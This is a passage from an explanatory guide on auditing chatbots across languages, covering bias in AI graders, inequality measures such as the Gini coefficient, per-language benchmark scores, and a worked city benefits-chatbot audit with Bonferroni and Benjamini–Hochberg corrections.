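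A grader can rank answers well in two languages and still accept more of them in one, because a bonus that applies to every answer in a language cancels out when the grader compares two of them. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, Skywork correctly ranked an answer that accepted this premise below one that challenged it. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the cut-off. Developers who check only a grader's rankings will not notice this difference.

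Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspect that AI graders give higher scores when they are less certain. Scores did tend to be higher in languages whose text was less predictable to the models, but scores still differed by language after the researchers controlled for predictability.

Such a grader can completely hide a gap between languages in an audit. In the invented example below, the chatbot gives good answers less often in Hindi, but the grader passes half of the bad Hindi answers.

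| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really good | 80% | 60% |
| Good answers that the grader passes | 95% | 95% |
| Bad answers that the grader passes | 5% | 50% |
| All answers that the grader passes | 77% | 77% |

The Hindi pass rate is 0.60 × 95 plus 0.40 × 50, or 77 percent, the same as in English, so the pass rates do not show the real gap of 20 points.

In the example, as in the study, bad answers get the inflated scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the worse answer in each pair. *MM-Eval* (2024) compared scores for good and bad answers and found that graders in less-resourced languages marked bad answers too high and good answers too low.

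A grader like that can also produce a false gap. Suppose it passes only 80 percent of good Hindi answers, still passes half of the bad ones, and marks English as before. On an easy test where 95 percent of answers are good in both languages, it would pass 90.5 percent in English and 78.5 percent in Hindi, a false gap of 12 points. So an auditor can't assume that a biased grader always favours the same language, or that a gap is real because the grader is known to be lenient.

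### Do graders prefer English?

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested whether AI graders' choices change with the language, using a procedure called Judge-LS. It starts with 419 pairs of answers in which the better answer is already known. A language model translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to preserve every mistake. Four graders then chose the better answer in each version, seeing the two answers in both orders.

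All four graders were most accurate in English. Their accuracy was 2.7 to 6.0 points lower in Chinese, and changing the language from English to Chinese or the mixture altered 10.7 to 14.4 percent of verdicts. Some of those changes are ordinary instability, since swapping the order of the answers in English altered 12.1 percent of verdicts on average. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that language matters, because random changes in verdicts would not favour English in all four graders.

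To test whether the graders preferred one language, Yin had them compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They rated the two as tied 82 to 98 percent of the time, and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often. So although these graders were less accurate in Chinese, they were not biased towards English.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI graders a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. Most of the graders favoured English answers, especially when the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured the English answer and others favoured the answer in that language. The graders were least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them did little better than guessing.

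The studies used different graders and languages and asked the graders to compare different things, so their results do not contradict each other. They show that a preference found in one test may not hold in another. Even the direction of the preference can change with the task, since graders that score one answer at a time tend to favour less-resourced languages. Most language audits score answers this way, so the results of Zhou, Resck and colleagues are the more relevant warning for them.

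### Calibrating a grader in each language

Researchers often check an AI grader only in English, where it is likely to be most reliable. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI graders in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, the researchers compared the grader with people or known answers in at least one language. But one team built a grader for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, and three other teams used graders in low-resource languages without any such check.

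Zhou, Resck and colleagues subtracted each language's average bonus from their reward models' scores, and the difference in acceptance rates fell from an average of 33.4 points to 11.6. This worked because the content was identical in every language, so any difference in average scores had to come from the translation or the grader. In an audit, the chatbot writes different answers in each language, so subtracting the averages would erase the gap the auditor wants to measure. The auditor would first have to estimate the bonus from a separate set of translated answers.

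Another shortcut is to translate every answer into English before grading it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation quality, used graders that read only English text translated back from other languages. The graders agreed with human raters equally well in low- and high-resource languages. But their average scores matched the human averages in low-resource languages and were about 0.3 points lower, on a five-point scale, in better-resourced ones. So a grader may treat languages differently even when it reads only English. Translation can also hide awkward Spanish that would put off a reader, and readability formulas miss this too.

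The most reliable method is to have native speakers grade a random sample of the chatbot's answers in each language, without seeing the AI grader's marks. In the earlier example, with 1,000 answers in each language, people might grade 200 of them. In Hindi, people pass 60 percent of the sample and the grader passes 77 percent, so the auditor subtracts 17 points from the grader's overall result. In English, people pass 80 percent and the grader passes 77 percent, so the auditor adds 3 points. The corrected scores are 60 percent in Hindi and 80 percent in English, which restores the 20-point gap. Real samples would not match the true rates so exactly, so the confidence interval for the gap has to include the uncertainty in each correction.

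The auditor should report how often the grader passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones, separately for each language, because an overall agreement rate can hide bias. A grader that agrees with people on 90 percent of answers could be making mistakes in both directions, which cancel out, or only in favour of one language. If few answers are bad, a random sample may contain too few of them to measure how often the grader passes them, and the auditor will need to add some. Those extra answers should not count towards the correction above, which depends on a random sample.

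Human raters need calibrating too. If one team grades the English answers and another the Hindi ones, the Hindi team may be stricter. Bilingual raters can grade some answers in both languages, or both teams can grade the same 50 answers, carefully translated. These shared answers work like the anchors in item response theory. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal tried a simpler control, generating customer-support dialogues with identical settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. But identical settings do not guarantee equally good dialogues, and only the Estonian ones had ratings from native speakers to check the AI graders against.

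Calibrating the AI grader against human grades helps least in languages where the grader makes the most mistakes. If the answers are independent, combining the 200 human grades with the AI grader's 1,000 is about as informative in English as having 450 human grades. In Hindi, where the grader makes many more mistakes, the combination is only about as informative as 230 human grades. An auditor with money for more human grading should therefore spend most of it on Hindi.

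## Comparing dozens of languages: what a single fairness score hides

An auditor can find native speakers to check a grader in two or three languages, but is unlikely to find them for 60. Studies on that scale mostly use multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark. These studies also produce so many scores that readers want a single number for how equally a model treats languages. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, tested seven open-weight models in 63 languages and argue that the usual numbers of this kind don't distinguish a good model from one that is equally bad in every language.

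The team, mostly at Microsoft Research India, used nine understanding benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge, and six reasoning benchmarks, which cover mathematics and common sense. The models had between 3.5 billion and 122 billion parameters, so the study included none of the leading commercial systems.

### Three measures of inequality

The simplest measure is the best score minus the worst. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, compares every language with every other. For *L* languages with an average score of *μ*, it is

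(sum of the differences between all pairs of scores) / (*L*²*μ*).

All three measures are zero when every language has the same score. The table applies them to three invented models.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Average | Best minus worst | Coefficient of variation | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model B | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 37.5 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
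| Model C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A scores at least twice as high as Model C in every language, even though C looks perfectly fair. Models A and B tie on the last two measures because B's scores are exactly half of A's and both measures divide by the average. If the auditor calculated the Gini coefficient from wrong answers instead of right ones, it would be 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B.

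Multiple-choice tests make this problem worse. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25 percent in every language, so a very weak model tends to look fair.

Two models in Uppadhyay and colleagues' study show the same thing with real scores. On understanding tasks, Sarvam-30B averaged 35 percent and Aya-Expanse-32B 56 percent, but their Gini coefficients were 0.110 and 0.112, so Sarvam looks very slightly fairer. Yet across both kinds of task, Aya scored higher in the languages with the fewest resources (47 percent) than Sarvam did in English (45 percent).

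One remedy is an index by the economist Amartya Sen, which multiplies the average score by one minus the Gini coefficient. It gives Model A 69, Model B 34 and Model C 30, a sensible order. But a model that scored 69 in all four languages would tie with Model A, despite scoring 21 points lower in English and 9 points higher in Swahili. Auditors who rank models by this index treat those differences as cancelling out, perhaps without realizing it.

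### Fairness relative to other models

In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen reanalysed 1,364 published scores for 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. They found that a model that scores higher overall does not always score more evenly across languages. Two small, older models, mT5-Base and mBERT, scored lower than GPT-4 but more evenly. Both had extra training for the tasks, which may have affected how even their scores were. Among OpenAI's models, the newer ones scored both higher and more evenly.

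To compare languages fairly, Hu and colleagues had to adjust for how difficult each dataset was. Haitian Creole appeared in only one dataset, an easy one, so a plain average placed it among the ten best-served languages, but it ranked 34th after the adjustment.

They then divided each model's score by the score a typical model would get in the same language on the same dataset, and calculated the coefficient of variation of these ratios. This measures whether a model does as well in each language as models currently can, which is how they define fairness, so it leaves out any gap that all models share. If a typical model scores 80 in English and 40 in Swahili, another model with those scores has a ratio of 1 in both languages and counts as perfectly fair, even though its Swahili speakers get half as many correct answers as its English speakers.

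### Splitting a score into its parts

Both studies use a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that splits each score into parts. In its simplest form,

score = overall average + benchmark + language + model + remainder.

Suppose the overall average is 60. A fairly easy benchmark adds 6 points, Telugu subtracts 9 and a strong model adds 5, so the expected score is 62. If the real score is 55, the remainder is −7. It may be chance, or it may come from an interaction, of which there are three kinds:

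- **Model and language:** this model does worse in Telugu than its other scores suggest, whatever the benchmark.
- **Benchmark and language:** all models do worse in Telugu on this benchmark, perhaps because of a bad translation.
- **Benchmark and model:** this model does worse on this benchmark in every language.

Hu and colleagues left interactions out because they had too little data. Uppadhyay and colleagues included all three pairwise interactions between model, benchmark and language. They left out the three-way interaction because they had only one score for each combination of the three factors and could not separate the interaction from noise.

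The method is called "mixed" because it estimates a separate, fixed effect for each benchmark but treats the languages and models as samples from larger groups, much as the psychologists who followed Clark treated words. It also estimates how widely each group varies. When a language has few scores, the method pulls its estimate towards the average, which makes a fluke less likely to put that language at the top or bottom of a ranking.

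The standard deviation across languages was 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning, so many languages deviate from the average by more than that. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the best and worst of four randomly chosen languages will be about 16 points apart on understanding, and the best and worst of 63 about 36 points apart. The gap between best and worst therefore can't be used to compare an audit of four languages with an audit of 63.

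The differences are too consistent to be noise. Uppadhyay and colleagues ranked the languages by each of the seven models' scores on each benchmark. Agreement between the rankings, measured with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was typically about 0.75. They conclude that this rules out the most harmless explanations, but it does not rule out mistranslated questions. Questions that lose their meaning in Telugu will lower all seven models' Telugu scores, which also makes the rankings agree.

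### Scores by resource tier

The study groups languages into five resource tiers, using a 2020 classification by Joshi and colleagues. The table shows average scores across the seven models.

| Resource tier | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 43% | 38% |
| 2 | 46% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 54% | 67% |
| 5 (most resources) | 68% | 71% |

According to the paper, scores nearly double from the bottom tier to the top. That is roughly right for reasoning, but understanding scores rise by only 57 percent. The paper lists English as the only language in the fifth tier, so part of the 14-point rise in understanding from the fourth tier to the fifth may come from using tests that English speakers wrote and others translated.

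A tier's average score can be close to the scores of only a few of its languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of open models on a task where guessing scores 50 percent. The largest Gemma 3 model averaged 66.7 percent in the lowest tier, with a spread of 22 points, and 98.6 percent in the highest, with a spread of 0.6 points. The lower average also looks better than it is, because 66.7 percent is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

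Uppadhyay and colleagues then added six facts about each language to their regression: its resource tier, its script, its family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. Adding them reduced the typical unexplained deviation from 7.8 points to 3.5 on understanding and from 8.8 to 2.1 on reasoning. Statisticians usually report this as a share of the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The six facts explain 79 percent of the variance between languages on understanding and 92 percent on reasoning.

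Despite those high percentages, the unexplained deviation on understanding is still nearly half of the original deviation. The estimates are also uncertain, with 90 percent intervals of 57 to 93 percent for understanding and 73 to 99 percent for reasoning. The paper's glossary lists about 19 families and 18 scripts for 63 languages, so many of these categories can have only one or two members. When only one of the languages uses a script, the script gives the regression little more information than the language's name would.

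As a harder check, the researchers hid one language at a time from a benchmark and had a separate program predict each model's score in it. The predictions were off by an average of 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. In the lowest tier the errors were 7 and 11 points, although the program often had the hidden language's scores from other benchmarks. An auditor who used such predictions instead of testing would rely on them most for the languages where they are least accurate.

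### Predictors and causes

The strongest predictor of a language's scores in the study is how similarly the model represents that language and English. A model represents each sentence it reads as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave each model the same sentences in English and in other languages and measured how similar the patterns of numbers were. Languages whose patterns were one standard deviation more similar to those for English scored 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning.

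Uppadhyay and colleagues call this similarity the most robust "lever" for closing gaps, but acknowledge that all their results are correlations. Making a model represent Telugu more like English might raise its Telugu scores. But more Telugu training text might improve both the similarity and the scores, in which case changing the similarity alone would do little. The estimates are compatible with this explanation. Adding similarity to the regression cut the apparent effect of resource tier from 3.8 points to 2.2 on understanding and from 5.7 to 3.7 on reasoning, which shows that the two predictors overlap.

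In an experiment by Han and colleagues, making models treat languages more alike improved their answers to academic questions but worsened their answers to questions about local life. Most of the benchmarks in this study are closer to academic questions, so they could detect the improvement and miss most of the loss.

Predictors that rise and fall together are hard to separate, even in a careful experiment. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models to form the plurals of 30 invented words in each of four languages. If simple grammar helps, accuracy should be highest in English, followed by Spanish, Catalan and Greek. If a large community of speakers helps, the order should be English, Spanish, Greek, Catalan. The two predictions differ only in the order of Greek and Catalan,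 so the comparison depends largely on that pair. The researchers also used community size as a stand-in for training data, though they point out that Catalan is better represented online than its number of speakers suggests.

An average across models can also hide how a predictor works. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted how many tokens each model needs per word, since a model that breaks a language into many small pieces may reason less well in it. On reasoning tasks, models scored an average of 5 points lower in a language with one standard deviation more tokens per word, but the interval ran from 11 points lower to 1 point higher. The researchers treat this average as no effect, although the interval is also consistent with a large one. Their finding that the effect varied by about 6 points from one model to another is better supported. Splitting words into many tokens seems to lower scores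 noticeably in some models and very little in others.

### What a multilingual average mixes together

The full regression also shows which differences account for the variation in scores. The percentages below are shares of the variation that remains after controlling for benchmark difficulty and the predictors above.

| Source of variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
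| Benchmark and model together | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model and language together | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark and language together | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Effect of tokens per word, by model | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Language alone | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The figure in the row for language is small because the predictors have already accounted for most of the differences between languages, so it doesn't show that language hardly matters.

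On understanding, two-thirds of the remaining variation comes from some models being consistently better than others. This is probably partly because five of the nine benchmarks are versions of the same test, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model that does well on one version will do well on the others. The share also depends on which models the researchers chose. Their seven models averaged from 35 to 74 percent on understanding, and seven models closer to each other in strength would have given a smaller share.

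On reasoning, the largest share comes from particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks. These tests have less in common. Two pose mathematics problems, and the others ask the model to understand a passage, pick the ending of a story, identify a cause or effect, or decide what a pronoun refers to. The mathematics tests also require the model to write out an answer, from which a program extracts the number. This extraction can fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning, as it did in the mathematics tests that Peter and colleagues corrected.

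Changing the mix of benchmarks can reverse the order of two models on a single reasoning average. Suppose one model scores 80 on mathematics and 50 on common sense, and another scores 60 and 65. With two mathematics benchmarks and four common-sense benchmarks, as in this study, the second model leads 63 to 60. With four mathematics benchmarks and two common-sense benchmarks, the first leads 70 to 62.

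The mix of benchmarks can also create a false language gap. One reading benchmark in the study covers 62 languages, another test covers six, and one of the mathematics tests covers only Indian languages and English. A model that is bad at mathematics in every language will have a lower average in the languages that have a mathematics test, so it may look biased against Indian languages. The auditor can avoid this by comparing languages only on benchmarks that include all of them, or by publishing the results for each benchmark separately.

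Even then, an average over models does not show which one to use. A model typically scores 4 or 5 points higher or lower in a given language than its own average and the language's average would predict, so a hospital with many Tamil-speaking patients needs each model's score in Tamil.

### How the strongest models score by language

Some developers now publish scores by language. Anthropic first included such tests in a system card, its report on a new model, in February 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its newest figures, on a page for software developers called *Multilingual support*, cover English and 14 other languages. They come from Global-MMLU, which extends the MMLU test to 42 languages. The table shows six of the 14, with each model's score given as a percentage of its English score.

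| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The improvement has been fast. In an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, models' Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1 to 78.9 percent of their English scores. That version used a different translation of the questions, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the change of translation is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

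Gaps between languages are much wider in Haiku, the smallest of the four models, than in Fable. A company that switches to a small model to save money will therefore leave Yoruba speakers further behind. Anthropic also ran every model at its highest effort setting, which lets the model think longest before answering, but many products use a lower setting.

A percentage of the English score, like the Gini coefficient, doesn't measure how good the answers are. Model C scores 30 points in every language, so it would get 100 percent in all of them. These ratios can also hide a large rise in errors, as cancer detection rates can when judged by the four-fifths rule. If Haiku scored 90 in English, it would score 78 in Yoruba, and its share of wrong answers would rise from 10 to 22 percent.

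Anthropic leaves out questions that the model did not answer or that a safety filter blocked. These make up as much as 1.7 percent of the total for a score, which is larger than any of Fable's gaps. An unanswered question is also a failure for the user, and the table does not show whether such failures are more common in Yoruba than in English.

Independent tests likewise find small gaps in some leading models. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 percent on mathematics in English and 96.4 percent in low-resource languages. On science it scored 86.5 and 86.1 percent. The mathematics gap is under 3 points, but the error rate rises from 0.8 to 3.6 percent. Small open-weight models did far worse. On a translation error scale, where lower is better, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 14.8 and 17.6 in low-resource languages, compared with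 3.5 for the best systems. Both models are old, and newer open ones may have narrowed the difference.

Larger gaps between languages appear when the task is harder than multiple choice. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. On one set of tasks, Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 percent in English but only about 37 percent in Spanish, German and French. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain this, because these languages are among the best-resourced in the world. In ISD's election audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse in Spanish, where its score was 78 percent of its English score. The newer Sonnet 5.5's 99 percent in Spanish on Global-MMLU does not show that it would give Spanish-speaking voters complete answers.

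### Languages missing from the tables

Anthropic's page leaves out 27 of the 42 languages in Global-MMLU, including Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese, Amharic, Hausa and Somali. Anthropic advises developers there to test any language their users need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has results for Claude Fable 5.1 on Global-MMLU and on MILU, a test of Indian languages, which adds coverage in one region.

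Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan African languages in the table, and they can't represent the rest. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0, now an old model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Languages with fewer resources, such as Wolof, had the weakest results.

*M-GATE* reports scores for ten languages missing from Anthropic's table. On its harder translation tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 out of 1 in Maltese, but only 0.63 in Quechua and 0.62 in Fijian. GPT-5.5 at its high setting scored 0.88, 0.64 and 0.65, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, 0.58 and 0.55. Models have improved in these languages too, as the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.38 in Fijian. Still, Fable 5's gap of about 0.3 between Maltese and Fijian, which are in the same low-resource group, is far wider than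 any gap among Fable 5.2's published scores. The two tests measure different skills, but a reader who saw only the published scores would have no reason to suspect a problem in Fijian.

The tables also leave out some ways of writing a language. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, but Anthropic recommends using a language's own script for the best results. Uppadhyay and colleagues did include a benchmark of Indian languages in Latin letters. A developer whose users type this way would need a separate score, because a Hindi score from questions in Devanagari, the usual script, may overstate how well a chatbot serves them.

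## A worked audit: what to conclude when overall and factor-level tests disagree

Published scores can't show how well a city's own chatbot serves its residents, so the city has to test it. Wrong answers can cost people money. Harvey and colleagues mention that New York City's chatbot wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The invented audit below tests a city chatbot that answers questions about public benefits. An audit like this can produce results that seem to contradict each other, such as a clear gap between languages overall but no clear gap in any single topic.

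### The plan

The city wants to close its Spanish phone line at weekends and send callers to the chatbot. Before collecting any answers, the auditor writes this plan and gives the city council a dated copy.

| Part of the plan | What the auditor commits to |
|---|---|
| System | The public chatbot with its default settings, and a new chat for every question |
| Main languages | English and Spanish, with 800 matched questions |
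| Topics | Food assistance, rent help, health coverage and child care, with 200 questions each |
| Wider survey | 200 of the 800 questions, chosen at random within topics, also in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Haitian Creole |
| Repeat run | The 200 survey questions again in English, a week later |
| Grading | An answer passes if it is correct and covers every point on a list written beforehand; no answer counts as a failure |
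| Main comparison | The English score minus the Spanish score, averaged equally over the four topics |
| Largest tolerable gap | 5 percentage points |
| Minimum score | 70 percent in each language |
| Topic check | One test per topic, corrected for four tests |

The city will close the phone line only if the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval for the main gap is below 5 points. This is a non-inferiority test, which needs about 800 questions per language. The rule requires evidence that the gap is under 5 points, so the phone line stays open if the audit is too small to provide it. If one topic has a significant gap, the line stays open for that topic.

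Graders can see which language they are reading, but the auditor can hide which run an answer came from and how anyone else graded it. The auditor also shuffles the answers and shows nobody a running total. Both language teams grade the same 50 translated answers so the auditor can check whether one team is stricter.

A pilot with 20 questions can help find bad translations and unclear grading rules, but it is too small to give a useful estimate of the gap between languages. With 20 answers per language and scores around 80 percent, the 95 percent interval for the gap would extend about 25 points either side of the estimate.

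Under the plan, the city also allows the chatbot's developer only one retest, with new questions, because repeated audits give a chatbot more chances to pass by luck. A chatbot with a true gap of exactly 5 points has a 5 percent chance of passing one audit, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe a similar problem in hiring software. Some developers test a model for differences between groups, remove the data that contribute to them, and rebuild the model until it passes.

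The four results below are alternative outcomes of the audit. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations treat all answers as independent, but a real analysis would use one gap per question.

### A gap overall but in no single topic

Suppose the English score is 80 percent and the Spanish score 73 percent in every topic.

| | Answers per language | Gap | 95% interval, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
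| Each topic | 200 | 7 points | −1 to 15 | 0.10 |
| All four topics | 800 | 7 points | 3 to 11 | 0.001 |

The lack of a significant gap in any of the four topics doesn't rule out a significant gap overall, because four weak results in the same direction add up to strong evidence. In a single topic, a 7-point gap with a standard error of 4.2 points is 1.7 standard errors from zero. Combining the topics gives four times as many answers, which halves the standard error to 2.1 points, so the same gap is 3.3 standard errors from zero.

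This result is not unusual. If the true gap is 7 points in every topic, the test for each topic has only a 38 percent chance of detecting it. About one audit in seven would find no significant gap in any topic, and only one in 50 would find a significant gap in all four.

The auditor can report that Spanish speakers get worse answers on average across these topics, probably by 3 to 11 points. The phone line stays open because the upper end of the 90 percent interval is above 10 points. But the auditor can't say that rent help in particular has a gap, or that the gap is the same size in every topic. A true gap of 2 points in one topic and 12 in another would also fit these results.

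The next step is to read the failed Spanish answers and look for a cause that all four topics share, such as fewer web searches in Spanish. If the city needs to know about rent help alone, it will have to ask more questions on that topic. It would need about 570 rent-help answers per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point gap.

### One weak language that the omnibus test misses

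Suppose that in the survey of six languages, Arabic scores 71 percent and the other five, including English, all score 80. An omnibus test of whether the languages differ gives a p-value of 0.16, but comparing Arabic with English gives 0.036.

The omnibus test starts from the average. If the chatbot served all six languages equally, each would be expected to have about 157 correct answers out of 200. Five languages have 160 and Arabic has 142. The test squares these differences, adds them up and divides by the variance expected from chance:

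(5 × 3² + 15²) / (200 × 0.785 × 0.215) ≈ 8.0.

With six languages, the test statistic would average 5 by chance alone and exceed 11.1 one time in twenty, so 8.0 is not remarkable. Because the test allows for every way six languages could differ, it is less sensitive to a problem in just one of them.

The p-value of 0.16 is not evidence that the chatbot serves speakers of all six languages equally. But if the auditor chose Arabic because it had the lowest score, the p-value of 0.036 overstates the evidence that the chatbot serves Arabic speakers worse.

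### Correcting for five comparisons

Comparing each of the other five languages with English gives five chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold here becomes 0.01, so Arabic's p-value of 0.036 is not significant. Multiplying the p-value by five and comparing the result, 0.18, with 0.05 gives the same answer.

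The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged languages that are false alarms, on average over many audits. It has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own threshold, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.
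3. Find the largest p-value that is no higher than its own threshold.
4. Flag that language and every language with a smaller p-value.

In the survey, the sorted p-values are 0.036, 1, 1, 1 and 1. None of them is below its threshold, so this correction doesn't flag Arabic either.

The two corrections give different results when several languages look weak. In this second invented survey, the English score is again 80 percent.

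| Language | Score | p-value against English | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 67% | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Vietnamese | 69% | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 70% | 0.021 | 0.03 |
| Arabic | 71% | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Spanish | 78% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni flags only Haitian Creole, but Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four languages. Arabic has the same score and p-value as before, but this time the correction flags it. When four of five p-values are this low, they are unlikely to be mostly false alarms. But all five comparisons use the same English answers, so an unusually good English run would make every other language look worse. The repeat run in English helps check for this.

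In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in 13 languages, for a total of 299 combinations. For each combination, they asked whether a model's repeated answers to a prompt were more alike than answers by different people. If there had been no real differences, testing each combination at the 0.05 threshold would have produced about 15 false alarms.

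Davey and colleagues used both Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/299, the next with 0.05/298 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. It protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni does and never flags fewer results. In their study, 271 of the 299 differences remained significant. In the second survey above, Holm's method would flag Haitian Creole and Vietnamese.

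An auditor who plans to accuse a company of failing speakers of a particular language should use Bonferroni or Holm, because a single false accusation does damage. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for deciding which languages to study further, where a false alarm only wastes some work.

### Why it matters when the auditor chose the comparison

Suppose caseworkers had complained about the chatbot's Arabic answers before the audit, and the plan had therefore listed Arabic versus English as a separate comparison. The auditor could then report the p-value of 0.036 without correcting it.

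The Arabic answers are equally bad in either case, but a p-value describes how often a procedure would give such a result by luck, and testing one language is a different procedure from testing five and reporting the worst. If the chatbot served all six languages equally, there would be a 3.6 percent chance of a difference this large between Arabic and English, and about a 14 percent chance of one this large between English and at least one of the five other languages. The caseworkers' complaints are also evidence about Arabic, and they don't depend on chance variation in the survey.

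A plan also prevents the auditor from choosing the most convenient analysis afterwards. Comparing Arabic with the other five languages combined, instead of with English alone, gives a p-value of 0.005, or 0.03 after a Bonferroni correction for six such comparisons. An auditor could defend either method, but this plan makes English the reference, so the p-value to report is 0.18. The comparison with the other five languages is a good reason to investigate further.

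The auditor can tell the city that Arabic had the lowest score, 9 points below English (uncorrected interval about 1 to 17 points), but that the gap could be due to chance. The auditor can't conclude from these results that the chatbot fails Arabic speakers or that it serves all six languages equally well.

A follow-up with about 350 new questions in English and Arabic would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points. Asking more would be wise, because the true gap may be smaller. Even if the true score were 80 percent in every language, the lowest of the five measured scores would average about 77 by chance.

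### Opposite gaps that cancel out

Suppose instead that the main comparison between English and Spanish gives these results.

| Topic | English | Spanish | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Rent help | 84% | 72% | 12 points | 0.004 |
| Health coverage | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Child care | 72% | 84% | −12 points | 0.004 |
| Average | 79% | 79% | 0 points | 1.00 |

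The 90 percent interval for the overall gap runs from about −3 to 3 points, so the chatbot passes the city's main test. But a Spanish-speaking family facing eviction would get worse advice than an English-speaking one, and giving another family better answers about child care would not make up for it.

Both topic gaps remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, with p-values of about 0.015. A direct test of whether the language gap varies across the four topics gives a p-value of about 0.0007. Under the plan, the city must keep the phone line open for rent help but can close it for other questions.

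The auditor can report that the average scores are equal to within 5 points, but only alongside the results for each topic. If half of residents' questions were about rent help and a sixth were about each of the other topics, weighting each topic by its share of questions would make the overall gap 4 points.

Under the "bottom line" rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (2024 edition), if a whole hiring process shows no adverse impact on a group, federal agencies will usually not expect the employer to examine its separate parts. A city that followed the same approach would look no further than the bottom row of the table, and could miss gaps like these that cancel out in the overall result.

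An auditor should read the answers behind a reversed gap before trying to explain it. Davey and colleagues found that some very small models seemed to give unusually varied answers in Japanese and Basque because their text was incoherent. In the city's audit, the English child care questions might be harder than the Spanish ones, or the English web page might be out of date. Native speakers should check the questions in both topics, and the auditor should then retest both topics with new questions.

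### How much data an interaction needs

The audit could detect that interaction because it was very large. The gap was 12 points for rent help and −12 points for child care, a difference of 24 points. Most interactions are much smaller, and detecting them takes far more data.

Take a design with two topics, two languages and *n* answers in each of the four cells, and let *v* be the variance of a single answer. The language gap in one topic is the difference between two averages, so its variance is 2*v*/*n*. The overall gap is half the sum of the two topic gaps, and the interaction is the difference between them:

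- Variance of the overall gap: (2*v*/*n* + 2*v*/*n*) / 4 = *v*/*n*
- Variance of the interaction: 2*v*/*n* + 2*v*/*n* = 4*v*/*n*

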